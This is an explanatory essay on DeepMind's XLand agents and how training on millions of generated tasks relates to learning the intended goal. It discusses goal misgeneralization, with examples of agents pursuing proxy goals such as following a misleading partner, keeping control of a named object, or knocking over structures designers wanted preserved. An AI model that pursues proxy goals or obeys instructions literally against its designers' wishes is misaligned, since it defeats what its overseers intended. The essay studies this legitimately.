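# XLand, adaptive agents and generated worlds: does training on vast numbers of tasks give agents the intended goals?

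## The question: general goals or broad habits

XLand is a simulated three-dimensional playground where the AI company DeepMind trained game-playing agents in 2021 on millions of tasks generated by a computer program. Its successor project produced AdA (Adaptive Agent) in 2023. AdA improves at an unfamiliar task over a few attempts by using its memory, without any change to its network. Generative world models are neural networks that produce an interactive environment frame by frame in response to a player's actions, in some cases starting from a written prompt. One example is Google DeepMind's Genie, first published in 2024.

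Agents that train on enough different tasks often do well in games they have never played. They may have learned to pursue the goals their designers set them, or they may have picked up broad habits that usually earn reward. A good score is compatible with either explanation, but the two kinds of agent would behave differently in situations where the habits stop working.

### Learning from reward

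Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each timestep the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and a reward function gives the result a numerical reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions from its observations. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network. The return is the total reward from some starting point onward, usually with later rewards counted a little less. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the average return.

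XLand's version is very simple. As Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describe it, a player gets a reward of 1 at every timestep in which its goal holds and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 900 timesteps, about two minutes of play. The expected return is

$$V_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{900} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at timestep $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Discounting aside, this is the number of timesteps the agent can expect to spend with its goal satisfied. One detail will matter a good deal later on: the agent sees a first-person picture, a reading of things like whether it is holding an object, and a description of its goal, but it does not see its reward. In a new game it has no score to watch. It has to recognise success by looking.

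For years researchers mostly tested agents on the same game they had trained them on. Kirk and colleagues note that the resulting policies did badly in slightly adjusted environments, and often failed when only the random seed changed. The usual remedy is procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from a seed or a list of parameters, so new levels take almost no effort to make. With Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI, the standard protocol is to train on 200 levels and measure performance across everything the generator can produce. Held-out tasks are those that researchers use only for testing, and zero-shot performance is how well the agent does on one at the first attempt, with no further training.

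Held-out tasks that come from the same generator as the training tasks share their regularities. An agent that relies on one of those regularities will therefore pass no matter how many new tasks it faces. To detect this reliance, a tester has to change something that the generator never varied.

XLand's agents also differ from most earlier ones in being goal-conditioned, meaning that each receives a description of its current goal as part of its input. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) gives the standard form, a policy that takes both the state and a goal $g$, with a separate reward function $r_g$ for each goal. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, likewise distinguishes the goal given to the policy from the function that scores the result. Of the two, the agent receives only the description. It has to learn through training which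 states earn reward when the goal is "hold the purple sphere", and the training tasks determine how much of that relationship is worth learning. The intended goal of a goal-conditioned agent is therefore general, since the agent is meant to make true whatever description it receives.

### Competent at the wrong thing

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent trained to find the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. The agent would earn the same rewards for pursuing the designer's intended goal, reaching a door, as for pursuing a proxy goal, reaching something red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might head for a door or for a red object.

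If the agent heads skilfully for the red objects, that is goal misgeneralization. The agent stays competent in the new situation but pursues a proxy goal instead of the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, an agent that had always found a coin at the far end of its video-game level still ran to the end when the coin was somewhere else. They consider this more dangerous than ordinary failure because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one causes accidents.

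*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between the two kinds of failure with an agent in a 3D environment that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know. During training, a partner that knows the order often goes round with it, and the agent learns to follow. When the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent, which is incompetence. When they restore the view and swap in a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent crosses the obstacles as skilfully as before but follows the partner from one penalty to the next, scoring worse than if it had stood still. Unlike the agents in XLand, this agent receives its past reward as an observation, so it has evidence throughout that something is wrong.

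Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization only if the agent has the capabilities the intended goal requires in the new situation and its behaviour fits some other goal instead. They do not require the network to contain any representation of that other goal. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition is also based on behaviour. They ask whether the agent's path is more probable if something optimizing a reward function produced it than if an unoptimized device did. Researchers can therefore apply the concept without first settling what is going on inside the network, but they can't use it to tell a goal from a habit. The sphere agent may have had the goal of imitating its partner or a habit of walking after whoever is moving, and the definition covers both.

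### Why variety might help

The natural fix for the red-door problem is to paint some of the doors blue. An agent that chases red things then loses reward, so training changes its policy. At the scale of XLand, the hope being tested is that if tasks vary enough, pursuing any proxy goal will lose reward in some of them, and only the intended goal will survive training.

Broader training can teach agents the intended goal on a small scale. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid where apples earn reward, monsters take it away, and shields protect against monsters but earn no reward. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always present, kept gathering shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced stretches without monsters, and they behaved almost identically to agents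 trained at the full test length of 200.

Longer episodes helped because they contained the right kind of variety. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "distinguishing level" for a level in which the intended goal and the proxy goal require different behaviour, so an agent can pursue the proxy as well as possible and still fall short of what the designers wanted. Training on a million levels does not correct the proxy goal if none of them is distinguishing. If such levels are rare, an agent that gets them all wrong loses very little on average.

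Langosco and colleagues used procedurally generated, highly varied levels, but the coin stayed in the same place. They list diversity among the preconditions for goal misgeneralization, because an agent trained on too few levels tends to memorise sequences of moves and has no robust skill to apply to the wrong goal. So training on many tasks does less than it seems to ensure that an agent learns the intended goal. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is predicting, before deployment, which kinds of variety will matter.

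### Three accounts of a successful agent

The most hopeful explanation for an agent doing well on thousands of held-out games is that it pursues whatever goal it is given. It would read the goal's description, work out which states satisfy it, and pick actions that lead to them. New games would pose no special problem as long as the agent understood the description and could find a way to reach one of those states.

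A second possibility is that the agent pursues a fixed goal of its own, which training never exposed because pursuing it also produced the behavior the designers wanted. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training selects a network by its outputs, so any internal goal that yields good outputs is sufficient. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced creatures who care about food, company and many other things.

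Recent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can instil preferences that outlast the training that produced them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, most of them on one target and then on another. They then offered each agent every pairing of 24 objects. Training had not dictated how to choose between two objects, but one score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, correctly predicted which object an agent would favour in about 90% of the others. Features of the first target still influenced choices after agents had been trained on the second. However, these agents received no description of a goal and trained on at most two targets, so it remains open whether a lasting preference would form in an agent that has to read a new instruction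 in every game.

In XLand, an agent whose goal ignored the description would fail most games, so this account needs a subtler candidate, such as "keep control of whichever object the description names". Only the named object would change from game to game. Having control of an object helps an agent hold it, stay near it and move it somewhere.

The remaining account is that the agent pursues no goal and instead runs a collection of heuristics, behaviours that usually earn reward across many tasks. Cues trigger these behaviours whether or not they serve the goal the agent has currently been given. Stooke and colleagues report behaviours that seem to fit this account. Their agents seek out another player to see what it is doing, whatever their own goal, and they tag a player who holds an object relevant to that goal, whatever the player means to do with it. (Tagging removes the player from the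 world for three seconds and returns it to its starting place.) In its announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), DeepMind refers to "general, heuristic behaviours" and concedes that intentionality is hard to pinpoint, since much of what the agents do looks accidental yet happens consistently.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training selects for, argues that piecemeal heuristics do worse whenever an agent meets a situation for which it has no tailored habit, so training keeps shifting influence to more general motivations. But the essay adds that a patchwork of heuristics may suffice if the incentives in training vary little. XLand is hard to place here because its tasks vary enormously, but its goals are all combinations of a few relations, such as being near something, on it, seeing it or holding it, and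 their negations. More than one of the three accounts could also be true of the same network. An agent might follow its instructions among familiar players and fall back on habit otherwise.

### Hold the purple sphere

An agent might share an arena with one other player and receive the description "hold the purple sphere". If the sphere is in plain view a few steps away, all three accounts predict that the agent will walk over, pick it up and keep hold of it.

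If the sphere is hidden behind a wall, an agent that pursues the given goal searches for it, returning to the spot where it last saw the sphere if it saw it earlier. An agent trying to control the named object does the same. An agent that relies on a collection of heuristics probably has one for exploring when nothing relevant is in view, so it searches too, though perhaps with less use of what it has already seen. A purple cube along the way might also distract it. Hiding the sphere therefore tests memory and navigation more than goals.

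Changing the description midway is a more informative test, provided the tester chooses the new description carefully. If it becomes "hold the yellow pyramid", the goal-following agent drops the sphere and goes to find the pyramid. An agent that wants control of whatever the description names does the same, because the description now names the pyramid. Heuristics that depend on the description would also switch, unless the agent has a habit of staying put once it has found a rewarding state, in which case it might keep standing there with the sphere.

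Changing the goal to "Do not hold the purple sphere" is more revealing. The goal-following agent puts the sphere down. The control-seeking agent keeps holding it, since the description still names it, and tries to get it back any way it can if someone takes it away. An agent with a habit of grabbing the named object would also keep holding the sphere, but would be less resourceful in getting it back. In XLand's formal scheme, a player's goal stays the same throughout an episode, so a change midway is itself a new situation, and an agent that fails to react may just be bad at handling such changes.

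The third case involves the habit of tagging. Suppose the other player has picked up the sphere and is carrying it to the agent across a narrow bridge over a pit. If the agent tags the carrier, the carrier vanishes and the sphere falls into the pit for good. An agent that pursues the given goal waits, and so does one that seeks control of the sphere. The heuristic agent tags the carrier because its habit is to tag any player who has the object it needs, which worked in most games.

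Even this result would need a check, because an agent that pursued the goal but failed to foresee the fall would also tag the player. A tester could use a separate task to see whether the same agent keeps the sphere clear of the pit when it carries the sphere itself. If it does, and still tags the player on the bridge, habit becomes the better explanation.

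## How XLand builds its games and trains its agents

XLand assembles a task from a world, a game and the policies of any other players. The world is the arena's starting state, which consists of its terrain, its objects, and each player's position and equipment. The game specifies which states earn reward for each player. Because a program generates worlds and games separately, the same game can appear in many worlds and require different skills in each. An agent that has to be near a purple sphere can stand still if it starts beside one. If the sphere is out of sight, the agent has to search for it, and if the sphere starts on a slope, the agent may have to intercept it as it rolls.

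### Worlds

The terrain is a grid of tiles, which can be flat floor at one of six heights, ramps between heights, or diagonal pieces. An algorithm called Wave Function Collapse fills the grid one square at a time, and after placing each tile it rules out neighbours that would not fit. The largest connected region of floor becomes the playable area. The generator then stretches the tiles, sets the lighting at random and sometimes mirrors the layout to make it symmetrical.

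Objects come in three colours (black, purple and yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab). They vary in size and obey simulated physics, so they roll, fall and lean on things. Up to three players share the arena, and each has one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds, and the tagging gadget works on both objects and players.

Stooke and colleagues produced layouts that were hard to navigate by evolving worlds alongside a separate agent whose only goal was to be near a yellow cube. Their program started with one open room. It repeatedly made a slightly altered copy of an existing world, let the agent play it 100 times, and kept the copy if the agent earned reward in at least one episode but fewer than half. As the agent improved, the worlds it kept came to include long routes, forks, narrow ledges and hidden objects. The main training runs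 drew on these worlds.

The controls, gadgets and physics work the same way in every XLand world. The generator never makes an upper floor that players need but cannot reach by ramp, or a hole that a player cannot get out of. An agent can rely on all of this throughout training without penalty. The pit under the bridge in the earlier example would be new to an agent trained in XLand, and a tester would have to build it by hand.

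### Goals as logical formulas

The basic unit of a goal is a predicate, a statement about the current state of the arena that is either true or false. XLand has four kinds:

- near(a, b) is true if the two things are within a metre of each other. For scale, a player is 1.65 metres tall.
- on(a, b) is true if an object or player is touching the top of a floor of the given colour.
- hold(a, b) is true if the player has the object in its carrying beam.
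- see(a, b) is true for a player if the other thing is in its field of view. For two objects, it is true if nothing blocks the straight line between their centres.

These relations yield 212 distinct predicates when applied to players, floors and objects, and each predicate also has a negation. Slabs can be obstacles or tools, but no predicate includes them, so agents earn no reward for doing something to a slab as such.

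Predicates joined by AND form an option, and options joined by OR form a goal. One goal might be "hold the purple sphere AND be near the yellow cube, OR have the black pyramid on the orange floor". If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when predicate $j$ of option $i$ is true in state $s$ and 0 when it is false, the reward for goal $g$ is

$$r_g(s) = \max_i \left[ \min_j \phi_{ij}(s) \right].$$

An option's minimum is 1 only if all its predicates are true, and the maximum across options is 1 if at least one option is complete. Suppose the agent is holding the purple sphere on the far side of the arena from the yellow cube, and the black pyramid is on a grey floor. The values in the first option are 1 and 0, so its minimum is 0. The other option is also 0, so the agent gets no reward, even though it is holding the sphere. If the agent carries the sphere to the cube, the reward becomes 1 and stays at 1 while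 both predicates remain true.

Familiar games turn out to be very short in this language. Hide and seek is

$$g_{\text{seeker}} = \text{see(me, opponent)}, \qquad g_{\text{hider}} = \text{not see(opponent, me)}.$$

The two goals describe the same fact from opposite sides, so exactly one player earns reward at every timestep. A one-flag version of capture the flag, with a cube for the flag, is

$$g_{\text{blue}} = \text{on(black cube, blue floor) AND not on(black cube, red floor)},$$

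$$g_{\text{red}} = \text{on(black cube, red floor) AND not on(black cube, blue floor)}.$$

Because of the negations, a cube lying across the border counts for neither side. In the two-flag version, each player needs both cubes on its own floor. The formulas don't include guarding, chasing or stealing, so an agent has to come up with such tactics itself, and it has to do so without being told the other player's goal.

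The generated games have at most three options per goal, three predicates per option and six different predicates in all. A version of rock-paper-scissors reaches all three limits. A player can hold a yellow, purple or black sphere, and earns reward only if the opponent holds neither the same colour nor the colour that beats it.

Because reward depends only on the current state, no goal can require a certain order of events or restrict how the agent reaches the rewarding state. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, predicted in *Building agents that know how to experiment* (2021) that the agents would not generalise to goals outside this language. His example was "move all the pyramids near each other", since the agents have never come across the word "all". In a world with one pyramid of each colour, a tester could spell out that goal as three "near" predicates,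 which is well within the limits. So the agents might manage the task but still have no way to receive the instruction in its general form.

Generating goals purely at random would also have produced almost no games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The program therefore starts with a random pair of goals and edits them by negating a predicate, adding or removing one, or copying an option from one player to the other. It keeps the edits that bring the game closer to a target level of competition. As a result, agents train with players whose goals are the same as theirs, opposed to theirs, or anywhere in between.

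### The size of the task space

Stooke and colleagues estimate that a grid of 9 by 9 tiles allows more than $10^{16}$ terrains. To get a lower bound, they considered only every other tile, which leaves a 5 by 5 grid with six possible heights per tile, or $6^{25} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{19}$ arrangements. They sampled 200,000 of these at random and found that a player could get from any tile to any other in about 0.07% of them, which implies about $2 \times 10^{16}$ such terrains in total. With roughly 200 predicates, and goals made up of three options of three predicates each, they count more than $10^{18}$ goals and more than $10^{37}$ two-player games.

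The agents trained on a tiny part of the space of possible tasks. According to DeepMind, each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, which combined into 3.4 million tasks. This took over 200 billion timesteps, or about 850 years of play at normal speed. That averages about 65 full episodes per task, so the agents could practise individual tasks as well as sample widely.

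On average an agent met each world in about 850 tasks but each game in only about five, so training covered goals far more broadly than terrain. Large counts can exaggerate how different the games are. Holding a yellow sphere near a black cube and holding a purple sphere near a black cube are two goals, but they need the same skills, and all $10^{37}$ games draw on the same four relations. Still, with so many possible games and so few episodes of each, an agent cannot succeed by memorising a response to each goal and has to use the parts of its description.

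### What the agent receives

The agents' network receives the goal as a small table of numbers, not as words, although DeepMind's announcement refers to a text description. Each row is an option, each column is a predicate, and each entry shows whether the option includes the predicate, its negation or neither. A separate set of codes identifies each predicate by its relation and by the colour and shape of the two things involved. "Purple" has the same code wherever it occurs, which makes it easier for the network to apply what it has learned about one purple object to another.

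The agent receives its goal, a colour image of 96 by 72 pixels, its own acceleration and its previous action. It also receives information on whether it is holding an object, how far away that object is and how much force the beam is applying. It then chooses one of 2,100 combinations of moving, turning, looking up or down, grabbing and using its gadget.

The policy does not receive the reward as an input. The reward goes only to a component that estimates future returns during training, and that component has no influence on the choice of action. The agent therefore has to connect the codes for "near", "yellow" and "cube" with what it sees. But during a test it gets no sign that it has misunderstood the goal. If it has learned to treat some other state as success, it can stay in that state for the whole episode.

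### Choosing the training tasks

The agents learn with V-MPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that directly adjusts the probabilities of actions. The network estimates the return expected from the current situation. When play turns out better than the estimate, V-MPO makes the actions that led there more likely, but it limits how far a single update can move the policy. The discount factor is 0.99 per timestep, so a reward one minute away counts for only about 1% as much as an immediate one. Training therefore gave the agents very little incentive to make long plans, which matters for judging them later.

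Most tasks in XLand are useless to a beginner. An agent that moves at random will almost never get three objects into the right arrangement, and if it never earns reward it has nothing to learn from. Stooke and colleagues therefore pass every candidate task through a filter that compares the agent with a control policy that acts at random. If $R_\pi$ is the agent's return and $R_c$ the control policy's return, training uses the task only if it meets three conditions:

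$$\Pr[R_\pi > m_s] < m_{\text{solved}}$$

$$\Pr[R_\pi > R_c + m_{>}] > m_{>\text{cont}}$$

$$\mathbb{E}[R_c] < m_{\text{cont}}$$

The program estimates these quantities by running ten episodes with the agent and ten with the random control policy. The paper gives example thresholds for scores on the scale of 0 to 900. With $m_s = 450$ and $m_{\text{solved}} = 0.1$, a task is dropped as too easy if the agent scores more than 450 in even one of its ten episodes. With $m_{>} = 2$ and $m_{>\text{cont}} = 0.9$, a task is dropped as too hard unless the agent beats random play by more than 2 points in all ten. With $m_{\text{cont}} = 5$, a task is dropped if random play averages 5 points or more, because the agent could do well there without doing anything in particular.

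On the task "hold the purple sphere", random play scores close to zero. An agent that takes most of the episode to find the sphere might score between 100 and 400 each time, so it trains on the task. If it fails to find the sphere in three of the ten episodes, it has to improve on other tasks before it trains on this one. Once it finds the sphere quickly, it no longer trains on the task.

The same thresholds would exclude "do not hold the purple sphere". An agent that wanders at random satisfies that goal nearly all the time, so the control policy scores far too well for the task to pass. Yet this is one of the few goals that can distinguish an agent that follows its instructions from one that tries to control any object mentioned in them. Agents can still encounter the negation as part of a larger goal, such as standing near a yellow cube without holding the purple sphere, but they would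 rarely, if ever, train on it by itself.

The filter can also remove tasks that would correct an agent already pursuing the wrong goal. If the agent pursues that goal skillfully but earns no reward, it gets the same score as if the task were too hard for it. The filter then discards the task, so the agent can't learn from it. Tasks that pass the filter can correct the agent only where its mistaken goal earns some reward but less than is available. The filter was designed to pick tasks an agent can learn from, and there is no reason to expect it to pick out distinguishing levels.

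No fixed thresholds would suit a whole training run, so Stooke and colleagues train a population of agents, each with its own thresholds. Every 100 million steps, the program compares the agents on validation tasks that it doesn't use for training or the final tests. It expresses each score as a fraction of what the best mixture of known agents achieves in that game. One agent replaces another only if it does at least as well at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of these scores and is clearly better overall. An agent exceeds its 10th-percentile score in about 90% of games, so it cannot win by doing very well in a few games and failing in the rest. The program copies over the winner's network, training tasks and thresholds, then randomly changes some of the settings.

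This procedure, called population-based training, changed what the agents practised. From the third generation on, they faced stronger co-players and more competitive games. Their goals had fewer options, so they had less room to pick an easy one, and they had to change more predicates to get any reward. Nobody had specified these trends, which resulted from keeping the tasks that suited the agents' current ability and the thresholds that produced better agents.

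### Five generations

The team trained five populations in a row. Each new network after the first generation began by imitating the best agent of the generation before, a technique known as distillation. For the first 4 billion steps, training penalised the new agent for differing from its teacher in the probabilities it gave to actions:

$$\ell_t = (1 - r_{t-1})\, \text{KL}\left(\pi_t^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi_t\right).$$

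KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The factor in front switches the penalty off whenever the agent has just received reward, so the student copies how its teacher reaches a rewarding state but learns for itself what to do there. After 4 billion steps, the student learns from reward alone. The teacher also joins the pool of co-players, which initially contained only a policy that did nothing and one that acted at random.

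Distillation passes on behaviour regardless of why the teacher behaves that way. If the teacher explores by throwing objects around, or tags any player who has something it needs, the student starts out with the same habit. Later training removes the habit only if the habit lowers the student's reward on the tasks it trains on next.

In the first two generations, the agents were not even trained to achieve their goals in the ordinary sense. Under the plain reward, an agent that cannot see its score has a reason to leave things alone, because any change might turn a rewarding state into an unrewarding one. To get the agents to interact with objects, Stooke and colleagues used a method they call self reward-play. It rewards the agent for satisfying its goal, then for undoing it, then for satisfying it again, all within one episode. In place of the usual reward the agent gets

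$$r_t^{\text{srp}} = |r_t - r_{t-1}|,$$

which is 1 whenever the ordinary reward switches on or off. The program also treats each switch as an end point when it adds up future reward, so the agent learns to bring about the next switch as soon as possible.

An agent trained this way to "hold the purple sphere" picks it up, puts it down and picks it up again, although its goal description stays the same. To this agent, the description means something like "change whether this is true". The designers deliberately introduced this proxy goal because it teaches agents which objects matter and how to manipulate them. The measure of success in these generations was participation, the share of tasks on which an agent earns any reward. The last three generations trained on the ordinary reward. Since the imitation penalty applies only when the agent is not being rewarded, the third generation had little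 chance to pick up its teacher's habit of undoing a goal it had just achieved.

### The goal-attention network

The agent's network, called GOAT (goal-attentive agent), has a structure tailored to XLand's goals. It processes each timestep in several stages.

The image first goes through a convolutional network, the usual type for processing images. The result enters a recurrent network, which combines it with what it has retained from earlier in the episode. The recurrent network receives no information about the goal, and its output, $h_t$, is a general summary of the situation.

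A small network called the predicate predictor then uses that summary to estimate whether each predicate in the goal is true. For "hold the purple sphere AND be near the yellow cube", it might estimate that the agent is holding the sphere but is not yet near the cube. During training, the simulator supplies the correct answers, and the network learns from them much as an image classifier learns from labelled photographs. This is separate from its learning from reward.

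The network then applies attention, a mechanism that uses one set of information to select the relevant parts of another. Here, the goal and the predicted truth of its predicates determine what is selected from $h_t$. The network does this once for the complete goal and once for each option. Each pass also produces a value, the return the agent could expect if it pursued only that goal or option until the end of the episode.

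The design rests on a simple fact about goals joined by OR. An extra option can add rewarding states but can never take any away. If $V^*(g)$ is the best achievable return for goal $g$, and $g_1, g_2, \ldots$ are its options, then

$$V^*(g) \geq \max_i V^*(g_i).$$

If the network estimates a higher value for one option than for the complete goal, its estimates are inconsistent, and the agent would do better to act as though that option were its only goal. GOAT therefore blends the results for the complete goal and the separate options, giving by far the most weight to whichever has the highest estimated value, and passes the blend to the part of the network that chooses actions. Two further training penalties pull the result for the complete goal towards the blend.

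Suppose an agent can place a black pyramid either on an orange floor or beside a yellow sphere, and so far only the floor is in view. The floor option has the higher value, so the agent heads that way. If the sphere comes into view close by, the value of the sphere option rises and the agent can change course without any new instruction.

### What each part contributed

Stooke and colleagues tested how much the components mattered by removing or replacing them and training again. The main comparison resembled the third generation and ran for 20 billion steps per agent. It used the score at the 10th percentile to measure how well agents did in the games they found hard. Replacing population-based training with a simple set of eight agents with different settings lowered the best agent's score by about 20%. Also replacing GOAT with a simpler network lowered it by about another 30%. Removing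 only the task filter lowered the score by about 65%.

An agent trained without the filter could still draw on every game in XLand, but it did far worse. The size of the task space therefore cannot explain the results on its own, and the agents depended heavily on a procedure that chose suitable tasks.

The filter also mattered early in training. In a comparison starting from untrained networks, the full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Participation fell substantially as the researchers removed the filter, then the special discounting in self reward-play, and then self reward-play itself. With all three removed, the agent learned no meaningful behaviour. The researchers also kept training the fourth generation alongside the fifth, and the fifth overtook it even with equal training time. Starting afresh with a good teacher therefore helped beyond the extra training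 it provided.

These comparisons all measure scores, so they don't show whether a component makes an agent more likely to pursue the intended goal. A change could raise scores by making habits more effective. The researchers also did not report results with only the predicate predictor removed, so it is unclear how much of GOAT's advantage comes from the correct answers the simulator provides in training.

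### What the designers built in

Much of what looks like goal-following in these agents was built in before training began. The designers gave the network a goal already divided into options and predicates, so it did not have to work out the structure of an instruction. They used the simulator to train it to recognise when each predicate was true. They also built in a mechanism for comparing options, which the agent uses when it switches from one to another.

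In the discussion under *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, its author objects to the idea that the agents receive their goals in language. The network has a separate copy of its goal-attention module for each option in a goal, so the logic of OR is built into the network. A reader points out that goals with other structures can be rewritten as a list of options. Suppose a goal requires either A or B, and also either C or D. Four options express the same goal by pairing each of the first two predicates with each of the last two. But XLand's games allow only three options per goal, and even with a higher limit, such a regular pattern would seldom arise by chance.

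The separation between memory and goal may be the most important of these choices for interpreting the tests. Because the recurrent network does not receive the goal, it has no direct way of storing an old one, and a new goal description immediately changes which parts of the memory the agent uses. Stooke and colleagues suggest this may be why their agents can respond when the goal changes during an episode, even though this never happened in training. If so, their quick adjustment is evidence about the network's design at least as much as about what the agents learned from varied tasks.

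The agents still had to learn how to act. GOAT identifies which option looks most promising for an agent, but it does not specify how to climb to a ledge, recover a stolen cube or lose a pursuer, and it does not include a planner. According to the same essay, the learning algorithm is model-free, meaning that no component explicitly predicts what the environment or an opponent will do next, although a trained policy can behave as if it were making such predictions. Any ability to look ahead would have to develop inside the network during training.

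This is compatible with both goals and habits, because the value the network assigns to an option predicts how well the agent's own behaviour will do. That prediction can be accurate whether the agent looks for ways to satisfy the option or uses habits that usually work.

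## What theory says task diversity can and cannot select for

A goal influences training only through the rewards it produces in the states an agent reaches. This limits what training can teach, regardless of the number of tasks or the design of the network.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Suppose two goals, with reward functions $R$ and $R'$, give equal reward in every state that training reaches. If an agent is trained once with each, from the same starting weights and with the same random numbers, its first action is the same in both runs, so it reaches the same state and gets the same reward. The algorithm then updates the weights in the same way, so the next action is also the same, and this repeats until both runs end with identical networks. If $R$ and $R'$ call for different behaviour in some new situation, the network may follow either one, but the training rewards did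 not influence which.

The system's inductive bias determines which of the goals that fit the training tasks an agent learns. This bias is the tendency of a particular network and algorithm to arrive at some solutions more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect it to favour proxy goals that depend on simpler features than the intended goal does, or that produce reward more often.

A rough count shows how many policies can fit the same rewards. *Proposal*, an essay by Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner on how the resources needed to train general agents grow with the complexity of their tasks, starts with a policy in the form of a table that lists one action for every combination of state and game. With $|A|$ actions, $|S|$ states and $|G|$ games, there are $|A|^{|S||G|}$ such tables. XLand offers 2,100 actions, so if training leaves only ten entries untouched, about $1.7 \times 10^{33}$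 tables fit everything the agent experienced. Neural networks have far less freedom than tables because they treat similar states similarly, but which states count as similar again depends on inductive bias.

Training can fail to separate two goals even when their rewards differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an environment where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons will both press as often as they can. Someone studying the rewards could tell from the ten-second delay that they come from the lamp, but training selects networks by the reward their actions earn, and these two agents act alike. Only a distinguishing level, where the two goals require different actions, could separate them.

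In XLand, Stooke and colleagues treat two goals as equivalent if they reward exactly the same combinations of true and false predicates, and define the distance between two goals as the share of combinations on which their rewards differ. By this definition, "see a purple sphere or do not see a purple sphere" is the same goal as "hold a yellow cube or do not hold a yellow cube", because both always earn reward. But the measure covers every combination that could occur, and training may reach only some of them, so two goals can be far apart by this measure and still be indistinguishable during training.

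### What varied goals rule out

Regret measures how much an agent loses by pursuing the wrong thing. It is the gap between the best achievable return on a task and the return the agent gets. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write it as

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the level or task, $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $V^R$ is the expected return under goal $R$. Because regret compares the agent with the best possible policy, it separates poor play from a poor opportunity. On an impossible task every policy has zero regret.

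Each of Stooke and colleagues' evaluation worlds contains exactly 12 objects, one for each combination of colour and shape. Suppose the goal is always "hold X", with X drawn uniformly from the 12, and an agent scores 1 for holding the right object and 0 otherwise. An agent that ignores the description and always goes for the purple sphere is right one time in 12, so its average score is about 0.08 and its average regret is 11/12, or about 0.92. (XLand's actual goals never name slabs, so with those goals the agent would be right one time in nine.) More complicated goals make a fixed preference even less useful. If the goal is "hold X and be near Y", with two different objects drawn at random, an agent that always pursues the same pair in the same roles is right one time in 132.

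Training therefore puts heavy pressure on any agent that wants one particular object. But an agent that wants to control whichever object the description names has no regret on the 12 "hold X" goals. It loses reward only on goals where controlling the named object interferes with success, so the pressure on it depends on how common those goals are.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training may end with any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ on average. So if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, the assumption allows training to end with a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. If a share $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing,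 and optimal pursuit of the proxy can reduce the return by more than $C$ in each, this policy's average return can fall short of the best possible by more than $\beta C$. The theorem does not establish whether training will find such a policy.

Generating more tasks does not change $\alpha$. If one task in a million is distinguishing, a run of 3.4 million tasks contains about three distinguishing tasks and a run of 25 billion contains about 25,000. In both runs, an agent that fails every distinguishing task loses at most a millionth of the available return on average. The longer run gives training many more chances to correct the agent, but only if training still responds to losses that small.

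$\alpha$ is zero for a regularity that holds in every generated task, such as XLand's lack of inescapable pits. In later hand-built tests, the agents fell into such a pit. An agent that does this may have the intended goal but a false assumption about pits. The limit on what training can correct applies to an agent's assumptions about the world as much as to its goals.

### Obeying the description

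Another regularity in XLand is that the goal description always matches the reward, because a program writes a formula, gives it to the agent and computes the reward from it. When the designers want exactly what they wrote, the goals "make the description true" and "do what the designers want" earn the same reward, so no number of such tasks can show which goal an agent has learned.

This hardly matters for XLand itself, because the designers did want agents to follow the formulas, but it matters to anyone who takes XLand as a model for agents whose instructions will sometimes be mistaken or incomplete. Suppose a designer writes "hold the purple sphere", and the quickest route to the sphere goes through a tower of cubes that the designer wants left standing. The reward depends only on who is holding the sphere. An agent that walks around the tower arrives later and collects fewer timesteps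 of reward than one that knocks it over, so training on tasks like this would favour literal obedience.

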